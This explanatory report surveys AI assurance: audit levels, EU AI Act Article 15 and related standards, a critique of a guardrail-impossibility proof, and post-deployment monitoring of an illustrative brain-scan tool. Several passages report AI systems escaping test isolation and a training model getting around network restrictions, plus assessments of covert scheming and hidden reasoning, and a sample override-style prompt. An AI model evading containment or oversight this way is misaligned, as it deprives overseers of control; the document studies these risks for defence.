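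| AAL-2, moderate | Months or longer; some access to the internals of key systems, samples of training records, safety cases, and interviews across the company | Negligence; selective reporting of results; differences between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not examined; long-running concealment; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; significant safety gaps; large secret training runs | Deception that corrupts the auditors' own tools or involves several parties; tampering in the hardware supply chain | Several million dollars a year |
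| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections and physical tests of hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

The main difference between the levels is how much auditors must trust the company. At AAL-1 they largely accept what it tells them. At AAL-2 they repeat some of the company's tests and check whether staff followed the rules, but still assume the company is not actively deceiving them. An AAL-3 audit should uncover most deception, though a very sceptical outsider would still not rely on it when the stakes are very high. AAL-4 is for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat if it could.

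A higher level means more confidence in the audit's conclusion, even if that conclusion is that the company is unsafe. An AAL-3 audit that finds serious faults should leave readers less confident in the company than an AAL-1 audit that finds none.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for those with the most advanced models. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026. They thought that with heavy investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but they were unsure of both dates.

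### What developers have tried since

Auditors had already carried out some AAL-1 assessments when Brundage and colleagues wrote. The clearest step beyond that level came on 16 November 2026, when OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, each organisation gets the internal material its assessment needs, which can include unfinished models, source code, training data and conversations with researchers.

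Apollo is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. They will examine four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. If the last claim were false and a model could hide its reasoning, seeing no attempts in tests or internal use would be much weaker evidence that it had made none.

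Apollo's assessment is close to AAL-2 in duration and access but narrower in scope, because it examines one kind of risk, while an AAL-2 audit also covers the company's practices more broadly. It falls well short of AAL-3, which requires years of work and the authority to examine anything. thezvi welcomes the assessments but points out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which these agreements don't provide.

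The rules on publication limit what the public will learn. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI could therefore keep an embarrassing fact out of the reports by declining to confirm it, although Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

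## What standards and laws require

Laws and technical standards help determine what evidence the vendor of the brain-scan tool collects. Laws impose duties on companies that sell or use AI, and standards set out ways to meet those duties. Conformity means meeting the requirements of a law or standard. Even when a brochure truthfully claims conformity, the hospital still has to work out whether that is a reason to expect few missed bleeds or only shows that the vendor followed certain procedures.

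The main law is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. High-risk systems are those that could significantly harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies that work together, are writing standards to support the Act. The first, announced in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), covers quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to plan, check and record its work. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard numbered EN 304 223, covers attacks on AI.

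Some industries have their own AI standards or guidance. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has issued guidance on machine learning in aviation. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 covers autonomy in weapons. NIST, the US standards institute, publishes an AI Risk Management Framework that any organisation can use.

| Document | Scope | Evidence demanded | Binding? | Date |
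|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI systems in the EU | Declared accuracy; an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Yes | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EN 18286 | Companies that provide high-risk AI systems | A working quality management system | No, but it can help to show compliance with the Act | Published July 2026 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | AI systems intended for real use | Threat analysis, security tests, records and logs | No | Adopted 8 December 2025 |
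| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in production road vehicles | An argument, with evidence, that AI errors will not make the vehicle unsafe | No | Published December 2024 |
| EASA guidance | Machine learning that assists or works with people in aviation | Operating conditions, data quality, and records of training and verification | No | Issued March 2024 |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Realistic tests, including against opponents who adapt | Yes, within the department | Issued January 2023 |
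| NIST framework | Any organisation that builds or uses AI | Whatever measures the organisation chooses | No | Issued January 2023 |

None of these documents sets a maximum error rate for a model. Aviation regulators limit how often an aircraft system may fail, depending on how severe the effects would be, but the company has to work out what those limits mean for its detector.

### Article 15 and its delay

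Under the original AI Act, most duties for high-risk systems were to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products already covered by EU safety law were to start a year later. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both dates. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as biometrics, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The lawmakers attributed the delay to late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

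The brain-scan tool would probably be in the second group, because EU law treats diagnostic software as a medical device. But the vendor might not have to comply even after August 2028. A company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A hospital could therefore buy release 2.1 in 2030 without any evidence under Article 15, although medical-device law would still apply. The exemption also gives the vendor a reason to put off a redesign that would make the tool safer.

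The vendor also does not yet know exactly which duties it will have. The Commission can limit the AI Act's requirements where another product law already gives equal or better protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases. For machinery, lawmakers removed most of the Act's direct effect, and the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Civil aviation also has separate rules, but the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes them.

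The duties for AI inside a larger product depend on whether it is a safety component. The amended definition covers AI whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. An AI program that stops lift doors closing on a passenger would meet this definition, but one that decides which floor the lift visits next usually would not. The provider decides the intended purpose and could describe a component as a convenience, but it would still be a safety component if its failure endangered someone.

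### The missing standards

The Act leaves "appropriate" undefined. Companies are supposed to get the detail from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, submits a reference to it for publication in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard meets the part of the law that the standard covers.

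Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists EN 18286 as a harmonised standard in force from 14 October 2026. But the standard was written for Article 17 of the EU AI Act, on quality management, according to a webinar by the standards and certification company BSI (2026). A company that follows it must still show separately that its system is accurate, robust and secure enough for Article 15.

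Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists the standards on risk management, human oversight, cybersecurity and the accuracy of computer vision as still in development. The computer vision standard could matter most for a tool that reads scans. Until the standards are ready, the vendor has to decide for itself what Article 15 requires, and the authorities may disagree.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure for speeding up standards, in which a draft that does well in the enquiry stage can skip the final vote. The committee then deals with comments from the enquiry in the next version, so a standard could come into use while known objections remain unanswered. For instance, a commenter might point out that a test method counts three scans of one patient as three independent cases, and vendors would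 still use that method until the committee revised it.

### ETSI's security standard

ETSI's standard is already available. It has 13 principles, which cover five phases of a system's life:

- Secure design has four principles: teaching staff about attacks, designing for security, analysing threats, and keeping people responsible for the system.
- Secure development has five: tracking models and data, protecting the infrastructure, securing the supply chain, keeping records, and testing.
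- Secure deployment has one, on what users need to know.
- Secure maintenance has two, on updates and monitoring.
- Secure end of life has one, on disposing of data and models.

Several provisions would help against the attacks on the brain-scan tool. The vendor must publish a fingerprint of each model file it supplies, so that the hospital can check that nobody has swapped the file. The vendor must record where it got any public training data and how it used them, because ETSI accepts that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. If a model has abilities that the product doesn't need, the developer must manage the extra risk. For example, a tool that reads only scans might be built on a model that can also read text, which would give an attacker another way to attack the tool.

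ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. As part of a security assessment, developers must test every system they release, but ETSI only recommends that they use independent testers and share the findings with the operator. A vendor could therefore conform while doing all its own security testing and withholding the findings, although it would have to disclose any threat it could not resolve. Operators must keep logs, but ETSI only recommends that they analyse them, so a hospital could conform even if nobody read its logs.

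Conformity is also voluntary. The catalogue entry from EVS, the Estonian standards body, for *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists no related directive or regulation. A hospital that wants its vendor to follow the standard can require this in the contract, and could make the standard's recommendations compulsory there too.

### Cars, aircraft and weapons

ISO/PAS 8800 is the document that comes closest to requiring an assurance case. To follow it, car makers must argue, with evidence, that errors by an AI component will not make the vehicle behave dangerously. These include errors that occur when the component works as designed, such as when a detector overlooks a pedestrian in fog. Each car maker must use its own hazard analysis to determine how many such errors are tolerable. "PAS" stands for publicly available specification, which ISO can publish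 sooner than a full standard.

EASA's 2024 guidance covers models that stop learning before deployment. Applicants have to define the operating conditions, show that their data represents those conditions, and verify the trained model. EASA also asks for a quantified limit on how much worse the model may perform on new data than on its development data. Most of the other documents do not ask for such specific evidence about behaviour. But the calculation usually assumes that new data comes from the same source as the old data, so the limit would not hold after a change of camera or under attack. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on turning its work into formal specifications. ARP6983, a joint project of the engineering body SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE, covers the process for developing aviation products that use machine learning.

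The US defence directive has the most direct requirement for evidence about attackers. Its January 2023 version requires realistic tests of whether a weapon works as expected against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. It doesn't specify how many tests are enough, but a vendor could not meet the requirement by testing only ordinary cases.

The US Department of Defense also grades technologies from 1 to 9 by how ready they are for use. Carchidi explains that levels 1 to 3 cover basic research, levels 4 to 6 cover testing in increasingly realistic conditions, and levels 7 to 9 cover demonstration and use in a real operating environment. The defence analyst Mary Cummings argues that generative AI largely skipped the middle levels. Drones had 30 years of sustained military research and development, she says, while generative AI had none. She concludes from this, and from the models'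 errors and inconsistency, that generative AI should not influence the control of any weapon. The comparison is a good reason to demand more testing, though long development would not prove a particular drone safe either.

Organisations that follow NIST's framework govern, map, measure and manage their risks. They decide for themselves how much risk to tolerate, so two hospitals could both follow it and accept very different miss rates. In the United States, medical-device law would also cover the brain-scan tool. Under that law, a maker can get planned changes to a model approved in advance.

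### Two requirements put to the test

Article 15 requires the instructions for use of a high-risk system to state its accuracy and how the vendor measured it. A vendor could meet this requirement by testing its tool on 10,000 scans and declaring that it was right 97% of the time. (All figures for the tool are illustrative.) But 9,700 of the hospital's 10,000 scans show no bleed, so a program that never flagged anything would also be 97% accurate. A tool that caught 95% of bleeds and wrongly flagged 5% of scans without a bleed would be less accurate, at 95%, but far more useful.

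A better declaration would be that the tool missed 6 of 300 bleeds, or 2%. The vendor would have declared the tool's accuracy truthfully, but at 95% confidence the true miss rate could still be almost 4%, and it could be much higher on a new scanner or on scans that an attacker has altered.

The vendor must also show that the tool's level of accuracy is appropriate. Authorities would presumably reject a program that never flags a scan, but they cannot judge a tool that misses 4% of bleeds without knowing how the hospital will use it. That rate is within the limit for Use A, in which a radiologist reads every scan, but it is 40 times the limit for Use B, in which nobody reads the scans the tool clears.

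ETSI's standard requires every released system to be tested as part of a security assessment, but it sets no pass mark and does not specify how much time the testers need or what they must know about the system. A report that testers ran a standard attack on 300 scans and never fooled the tool could satisfy the requirement, even though a better attack might succeed on nearly all the same scans, as happened with many published defences.

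Another provision requires developers and operators to ensure that systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks". No current image model is likely to conform if that means all attacks, but if a reasonable effort is enough, a tool could conform and still fail against most skilled attackers. ETSI does not give a success rate that would settle which reading applies. It also lets operators consider cost and their own "corporate risk tolerance" when they choose controls, even though it is patients who would suffer from a missed bleed.

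Other requirements limit what a system can do. ETSI requires that an AI system receive only the permissions it needs on other systems. If the brain-scan tool has permission to reorder the queue but not to remove scans from it, it can't remove any scan, even an altered one, as long as the software that enforces the permissions works.

Good procedures also provide some evidence that a model can be trusted. For example, a vendor that keeps its final test scans away from the people building the model is less likely to report a misleading score. But a rigorous process is a weaker reason to trust a trained model than to trust conventional software, because reviewers can check conventional code against a specification. There is also little experience yet of how well following process standards for AI predicts failures in use.

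Carchidi argues that since about 2023, the organisations that adopt machine learning have done much of the work of making it usable, by rearranging their workflows around its poorly understood limits. A management standard can help them do this in an orderly way, but it does not change the mistakes the model makes.

A backup plan can also seem adequate but fail in use. Article 15 of the EU AI Act allows companies to achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe plans. Carchidi describes an incident in San Francisco, where the Act does not apply. When a power cut put traffic lights out of action in December 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights on. Waymo's remote staff appear to have been overwhelmed, and the company halted its service for the day. Stopping and requesting help is a reasonable plan when one car cannot proceed, but a test with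 one car would not show what happens when many need help at once.

### How the standards bodies answer

Standards writers have good reason not to set one error rate for all AI systems. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief by staff at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, argues that it may be impossible to prescribe accuracy measures and thresholds for every high-risk system. The brain-scan tool, for example, needs different limits for each of its two uses.

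The JRC staff want standards to make companies choose measures and thresholds, show that these suit the system's risks, and record the evidence. They criticise existing international standards for focusing on the objectives of organisations that use AI, when the AI Act is meant to protect individuals. They also want companies to show through testing that their safety measures work. Such a standard would require evidence of how each system behaves but allow thresholds to differ between products.

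The standards bodies say they are moving in this direction. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, EN 18286 turns legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified". *Artificial intelligence* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, says the draft cybersecurity standard EN 18282 will provide objective criteria for deciding whether a security measure adequately achieves its goal. Those criteria would be a clear improvement on "withstand" if they measure results, such as how often a stated attack succeeds, but if they only check whether the company carried out a test, it could pass with a weak one. ETSI's provisions could also become more precise with its companion document on assessing conformity.

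Some claims for these standards go too far. In Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*, Scott Cadzow, who chairs ETSI's committee on AI security, says the work behind the standard lets organisations have "full confidence" in AI systems that are resilient, trustworthy and secure by design. But according to the standard, which his committee wrote, a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after people apply controls. Cadzow may have meant only that a system with all three qualities deserves confidence, but the hospital would still have to find out whether its tool has them.

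The reply explains why a general standard has no threshold, but it does not show whether a particular vendor chose a sensible one. Under the AI Act, that judgement may fall to a notified body, an organisation authorised to check products against EU law. BSI's webinar quotes a rule that a notified body must carry out its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's. Its tests could produce independent evidence of how the system behaves, but only if the notified body has the skill to see that the provider's tests were inadequate.

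Some products will not go to a notified body. The European Parliament and Council note that if a product law lets manufacturers rely on harmonised standards instead, they keep that option when they add high-risk AI to the product. The only test results for such a product may then be the manufacturer's own.

### The gap between safety and security

One working group at CEN-CENELEC handles quality management and another handles cybersecurity. The car industry has ISO/PAS 8800 for the safety of AI and ISO/SAE 21434 for cybersecurity. Article 15 of the EU AI Act also separates the two topics, covering errors and faults in one paragraph and attacks in the next. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions and notes that researchers have paid them little attention.

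When safety and security standards are written separately, each team may assume the other has dealt with a problem. The hospital's safety engineers might measure how often the model misses a bleed, assuming that scans arrive unaltered, and leave tampering to the security team. The security team might protect the network and the model file, but treat a wrong answer on a scan from an authorised account as an accuracy problem for the safety engineers. A technician with a valid login could then alter a scan to hide a bleed, and neither team would have tested for this, even if both had followed their own standards.

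Security and safety requirements can also conflict. ETSI requires developers to provide security updates where possible and operators to deliver them, while a safety engineer wants to retest the tool after any change. A hospital that installs an update at once relies on a version whose miss rate nobody has measured, but if it spends two weeks retesting first, an attacker has two more weeks to use the flaw. The hospital can prepare by keeping a set of labelled scans ready for a quick test, or by having radiologists read every scan until the full test is complete.

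The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products, could make the gap harder to notice. A high-risk AI system that meets its essential requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, but only as far as the product's declaration of conformity covers them. A declaration might cover software updates and network access but not altered inputs. The system would then not count as meeting the requirements on adversarial examples, though a buyer who did not read the details might think that it did.

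The JRC brief says that the writers of the different standards should coordinate closely and refer to one another's work, though it does not claim that such a gap exists. It also recommends setting security goals mainly for the whole system, because measures that protect a model or its data may not be perfectly effective. One ETSI provision already combines the two concerns by covering attacks, unexpected inputs and system failures. Separate standards are practical because each field has its own specialists and one standard for everything would probably take even longer to agree. The hospital can still bring the evidence together by making one person responsible for a claim about harm to patients, whether a fault or an attacker causes it.

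### Outside checking in public policy

Governments have also tried to encourage independent checks. In September 2025, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, a plan to develop a market for these checks. The roadmap counted more than 524 companies offering AI assurance in the UK, which together added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It estimated that their contribution could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removed the barriers to wider use of AI. According to the minister's foreword, independent firms made up a fairly small part of this market and faced many obstacles.

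A larger market would help hospitals find assessors, but these figures measure only the market's size, not how independent the assessors are. The roadmap may also matter less than it did in 2025, since GOV.UK now labels it as a publication of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government.

In the United States, Illinois requires audits starting in 2028, while the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. A legal duty is harder to abandon when an audit becomes expensive or embarrassing. In both cases, what an audit can reveal will depend on the auditor's access, as in the proposed AI Assurance Levels.

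## Keeping or withdrawing confidence after deployment

When the hospital finishes testing release 2.1 of its brain-scan tool, it has evidence about one model, used by particular staff on particular patients, and about the attacks known at the time. Within a year, the vendor may update the model, a new stroke unit may bring in different patients, radiologists may look less carefully at scans the tool hasn't flagged, and someone may publish a new way to hide a bleed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that changes in calibration, communication links or the task itself can also undermine a claim that the evidence once supported.

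New attacks are the hardest of these changes to notice, because nothing at the hospital has to change. A tool that resisted every known attack in January may be easy to fool in June. Some researchers have asked whether a developer could ever make a system permanently secure against new attacks.

### Vassilev's theorem

Apostol Vassilev argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) that no finite set of guardrails can stop every attack. Guardrails here include prompt filters, training that makes a model refuse requests, and approval steps. NIST, where Vassilev works, announced the result in June 2026 as a mathematical proof.

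The argument extends Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement. Vassilev uses a 1974 version by Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs. It goes as follows:

1. Prompts can be any length, so an ideal system could receive infinitely many different ones.
2. A policy that forbids any prompts must forbid infinitely many. An attacker can always lengthen a forbidden prompt, for example by asking about the weather first and then telling the model to ignore that.
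3. The guardrails work like a checker, a program that confirms a statement only when it has a proof it can verify.
4. Consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
5. Now write a program that searches all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker confirms the statement. The only part of this program that grows with n is the number n itself, which takes few bits to write. A million, for example, takes 20. If n is large enough, the whole program is shorter than n bits.
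6. If the search ever succeeded, this short program would output a prompt that no program so short can output. That is impossible, so the checker never confirms the statement for any prompt.

Vassilev concludes that some harmful prompts will get past any policy. He gives a second version of the proof for real systems, which limit prompt length.

The six steps are a reasonable adaptation of Chaitin's theorem, but the conclusion does not follow from them. The statement that the checker cannot confirm is about the length of programs, not about whether a prompt is harmful. A filter can block a request for bomb-making instructions without computing the shortest program that would print the request. Under Vassilev's definition, the policy also blocks the forbidden prompts in the proof, so the proof never identifies a prompt that gets through.

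A filter that blocks every prompt is also a counterexample, because it stops every attack that arrives through a prompt. Nobody would want such a system, but a theorem about all finite guardrails has to cover it. To rule it out, the argument would need another premise, such as that the system must answer every harmless question.

The version for real systems has a further problem. If short programs can output all the forbidden prompts, the statement in step 4 is false. Vassilev counts this case as satisfying the theorem because the checker does not confirm the statement, but a checker has not failed when it does not confirm a false statement.

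The conclusion may still be right for any useful system that accepts free text, and other evidence supports it better than the proof does. Vassilev points out that ordinary language is ambiguous. A request to show how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief, and the filter may have no other information. He also cites a large public competition in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded nearly every time. The failure of many defences against altered images also supports the conclusion.

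### How much an unavoidable attack matters

Even if every system has some prompt that defeats it, attackers still have to find that prompt. Every combination safe has a code that opens it, but someone trying one 12-digit code a second would need about 32,000 years to try them all. Vassilev accepts that attackers cannot use his proof to construct a prompt, and he thinks this leaves room for defenders to make attacks harder.

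Finding an attack on a language model has usually been far easier than guessing a 12-digit code. Repeating an attack takes much less effort, because the first attacker can publish a prompt for everyone else to copy. According to Vassilev, when hackers find a weakness in one company's system, someone usually exploits the same weakness in another system soon afterwards. A hospital should therefore ask how hard it would be to find a new attack and how quickly it would hear of one that somebody else had found.

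Some limits do not depend on recognising harmful prompts. For example, the software that enforces the permissions of the hospital's letter-reading assistant does not read the letters, so ambiguous language cannot mislead it. Vassilev counts controls on actions as guardrails, but his proof does not show that they fail.

Limits on actions help much less when the harm is in the text. A chatbot that explains how to make a weapon does harm as soon as someone reads the answer. The limits also have to work as intended. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* describes several incidents in 2026 in which AI systems reached real networks even though developers thought they had isolated them for testing. OpenAI kept a few connections for purposes such as logging, then used AI agents to look for weaknesses in them. The agents found weaknesses in almost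 every service, and in October the company resumed training its most capable models with no internet access.

### Monitoring and updating

NIST concludes from the theorem that nobody can secure an AI system once and then leave it alone. Vassilev recommends that organisations keep a team searching for new attacks, update the guardrails whenever it finds one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding new attacks take more resources than attackers have. This advice is sound even if the proof is wrong, because people keep finding new attacks.

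The hospital could measure progress by recording how long skilled testers take to find each new attack on the assistant. If they needed two hours in January and 40 in June, the updates are probably helping. If the time stays at two hours, the updates may only be blocking the exact letters that testers have already tried.

An update can also bring back an old weakness. Developers check for this with regression tests, which repeat earlier tests on the new version. OpenAI reports using them to make sure its GPT-6 Astra model resisted methods testers had already found for getting around its rules.

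### What to log

The hospital cannot monitor the brain-scan tool without records that connect each answer to what later turned out to be true. For every scan, it should log:

- the release of the model, its threshold, and the scanner and its software version;
- whether the signatures on the scan and the model file were valid;
- the tool's score, whether it flagged the scan, and how long the scan waited;
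- the radiologist's finding, and any later diagnosis that contradicts it.

The later diagnosis matters because radiologists miss some bleeds too. If a patient comes back two days later with an obvious bleed, someone should recheck the first scan and correct the record. The hospital should keep the scans themselves where privacy rules allow, so it can test a new release on the cases the old one got wrong.

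### A drift alarm for the brain-scan tool

Drift is a gradual or sudden change in how a system performs after release. The quickest sign is a change in the number of scans the tool flags, because nobody has to find out the right answers first. (All figures for the tool are illustrative.) Suppose the tool catches 294 of the year's 300 bleeds and wrongly flags 485 healthy scans. It then flags 779 of 10,000 scans, or about 15 of the 192 in an average week. If only chance affects the weekly number, its standard deviation is:

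√(192 × 0.078 × 0.922) ≈ 3.7

The hospital could set the alarm three standard deviations from the average, so that it goes off at 3 or fewer flags a week or at 27 or more. Chance alone would trigger it about once every eight years. If a scanner update made the tool flag 15% of healthy scans instead of 5%, the average would rise to about 34 flags a week, and the alarm would have about a 90% chance of going off in the first week.

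But this alarm is almost useless for detecting missed bleeds. The hospital sees fewer than six bleeds a week, so if the miss rate rose from 2% to 15%, the weekly number of flags would fall by less than one. The hospital therefore has to count misses directly. It can do this in Use A because a radiologist reads every scan.

It could divide the bleeds into blocks of 100, each lasting about four months, and raise an alarm at the fifth miss in a block. A tool with a true miss rate of 2% would reach five misses in about 5% of blocks, or one false alarm every six or seven years. A tool with a rate of 10% would reach five in 98% of blocks, on average after 50 bleeds, or two months. The alarm is less reliable near the limit. If the miss rate rose to exactly 5%, the alarm would go off in only 56% of blocks.

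In Use B, nobody reads the scans that the tool clears, so the hospital does not learn about its misses. At the permitted miss rate of 0.1%, the tool misses one bleed about every three years, and a radiologist who checked a random 5% of the cleared scans would find one about every 67 years. Even if the miss rate rose tenfold, she would find one only about every seven years. The hospital would probably learn about the problem from patients who came back with worse symptoms. That is a strong reason not to choose Use B, even for a tool that has passed every test.

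Neither alarm would catch an intruder who alters one patient's scan every few years, because one extra miss looks like chance. The hospital has to rely on signatures to detect such tampering, and should investigate every invalid signature.

### Retesting and planned changes

An alarm detects a change after it has affected patients, but the hospital knows about some changes in advance. Before installing a new release, it can compare the old and new versions scan by scan, as Abtahi and colleagues suggest for detecting poisoning. If both versions miss 6 of 300 bleeds, but in different patients, the new one may have a new weakness that comparing only the totals would not reveal.

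Testers should also check each safeguard separately. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes an outside test of whether an OpenAI model could be misused for biological harm. With the separate filters switched off, earlier models had usually refused a set of requests for help evading screening, but an early variant of the new model rarely did. The full product, with its filters on, refused them throughout, so testing only the full product would have missed the change. SecureBio got access on 26 October 2026 and reported its preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, including a variant that refused every request even without the filters, and released the model on 17 November.

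If every retraining required a full regulatory review, vendors might put off useful improvements. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, addresses this with predetermined change control plans. Congress gave the agency a clear legal basis for them in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for devices with AI in December 2024. A vendor submits the plan with the device. The plan describes the changes the vendor expects to make, the data and tests it will use for each, the results the new version must achieve, and the likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the vendor can make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan.

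For example, the vendor of the brain-scan tool might plan to retrain the model for a third type of scanner. The plan could require the retrained model to miss no more than 8 of 300 new bleeds from that scanner and to lose no accuracy on the two existing scanners. The plan should also limit how many versions the vendor may try. Moving from Use A to Use B would change the device's intended use, so the vendor would have to submit a new application.

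These plans fix the standard of evidence before anyone knows the results, which makes bad results harder to excuse. But they cover only changes that the vendor makes and can foresee. They don't address changes in the hospital's patients, and an urgent fix for a new attack may fall outside the plan.

### Reporting flaws

Radiologists, patients and outside researchers will notice some problems that no alarm covers. A radiologist might notice that the tool keeps missing bleeds next to a certain type of metal clip. If reporting this takes half an hour and nobody replies, she will probably stop reporting problems. The hospital could put a button on the viewing screen that sends the scan, the tool's answer and its version number to a named person, who has to reply within a few days.

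US rules require hospitals to notify the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days when a medical device may have caused a death, and to notify the manufacturer within the same period when it may have caused a serious injury. The rules do not require a report when an AI tool misses a bleed and a radiologist finds it an hour later. Such near misses are far more common than deaths, so they can reveal a fault much sooner.

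Outside researchers need somewhere to report flaws and a promise that the vendor will not sue them for looking for them in good faith. Once the vendor receives a report of a flaw, it should warn every hospital that uses the affected release. It may have to keep the details of an attack private until it has a fix, but it can immediately tell hospitals to stop relying on the tool for certain scans.

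### Deciding in advance when to restrict or stop

People who have paid for a system and built their work around it may explain away a bad result. Before it starts using the tool, the hospital should therefore decide how it will respond to each alarm.

Switching the tool off is not always the safest response. Without it, delays harm 6 patients a year. In Use A, each miss causes 0.02 harms on average through delay, and up to 0.09 more if radiologists overlook 10% of unflagged bleeds instead of 1%. The tool therefore stops being better than nothing at about 55 misses a year:

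6 ÷ (0.02 + 0.09) ≈ 55

That is a miss rate of 18%. At a rate of 10%, the hospital could no longer claim that the tool misses fewer than 5% of bleeds, but switching it off would probably harm more patients than keeping it. The hospital might set these rules:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| 3 flags or fewer in a week, or 27 or more | Check the scanners for changes and reread that week's unflagged scans |
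| Fifth miss in a block of 100 bleeds | Withdraw the 5% claim; a second radiologist reads unflagged scans until staff find the cause |
| Twelfth miss in a block | Switch the tool off |
| Invalid signature on the model file | Switch the tool off at once |
| New scanner software | Send that scanner's scans straight to radiologists until the tool passes a retest |

A tool with an 18% miss rate would reach 12 misses in 96% of blocks. An invalid signature on the model file calls for a quicker response, because none of the test results apply to an unknown model.

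Someone with the authority to act also has to be on duty. In September 2026 an OpenAI model in training got around the company's network restrictions. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half more hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The hospital can rehearse a shutdown to find out how long its own staff would take.

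### Cruise loses its permits

In August 2023 California's Public Utilities Commission let Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car company, charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the department investigated, and the company agreed.

In the accident that Bloomfield and Rushby cite, on 2 October, a human driver threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise later told federal regulators that the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact. Pulling over was supposed to put the car in a safe state, but here it injured her further.

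The DMV changed its view when it learned about this second movement. It said that Cruise had at first shown it video only up to the moment the car stopped, and that it received the full recording on 13 October. Cruise disputed this. A law firm that the company hired found that staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor connection and had not mentioned the dragging.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service, and the Public Utilities Commission suspended the company's permit to carry passengers. This was 22 days after the accident and 11 days after the DMV says it got the full recording. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change the software.

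One accident is very weak evidence about a fleet's crash rate, but this one disproved the assumption that the car could safely pull over after any crash. Every car with the same software shared the fault. The DMV also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. That was harder to fix than the software, because the regulator depended on the company for much of its evidence.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

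OpenAI withdrew its confidence in GPT-6.1 Astra before the public had used it. On 28 September 2026, the company confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

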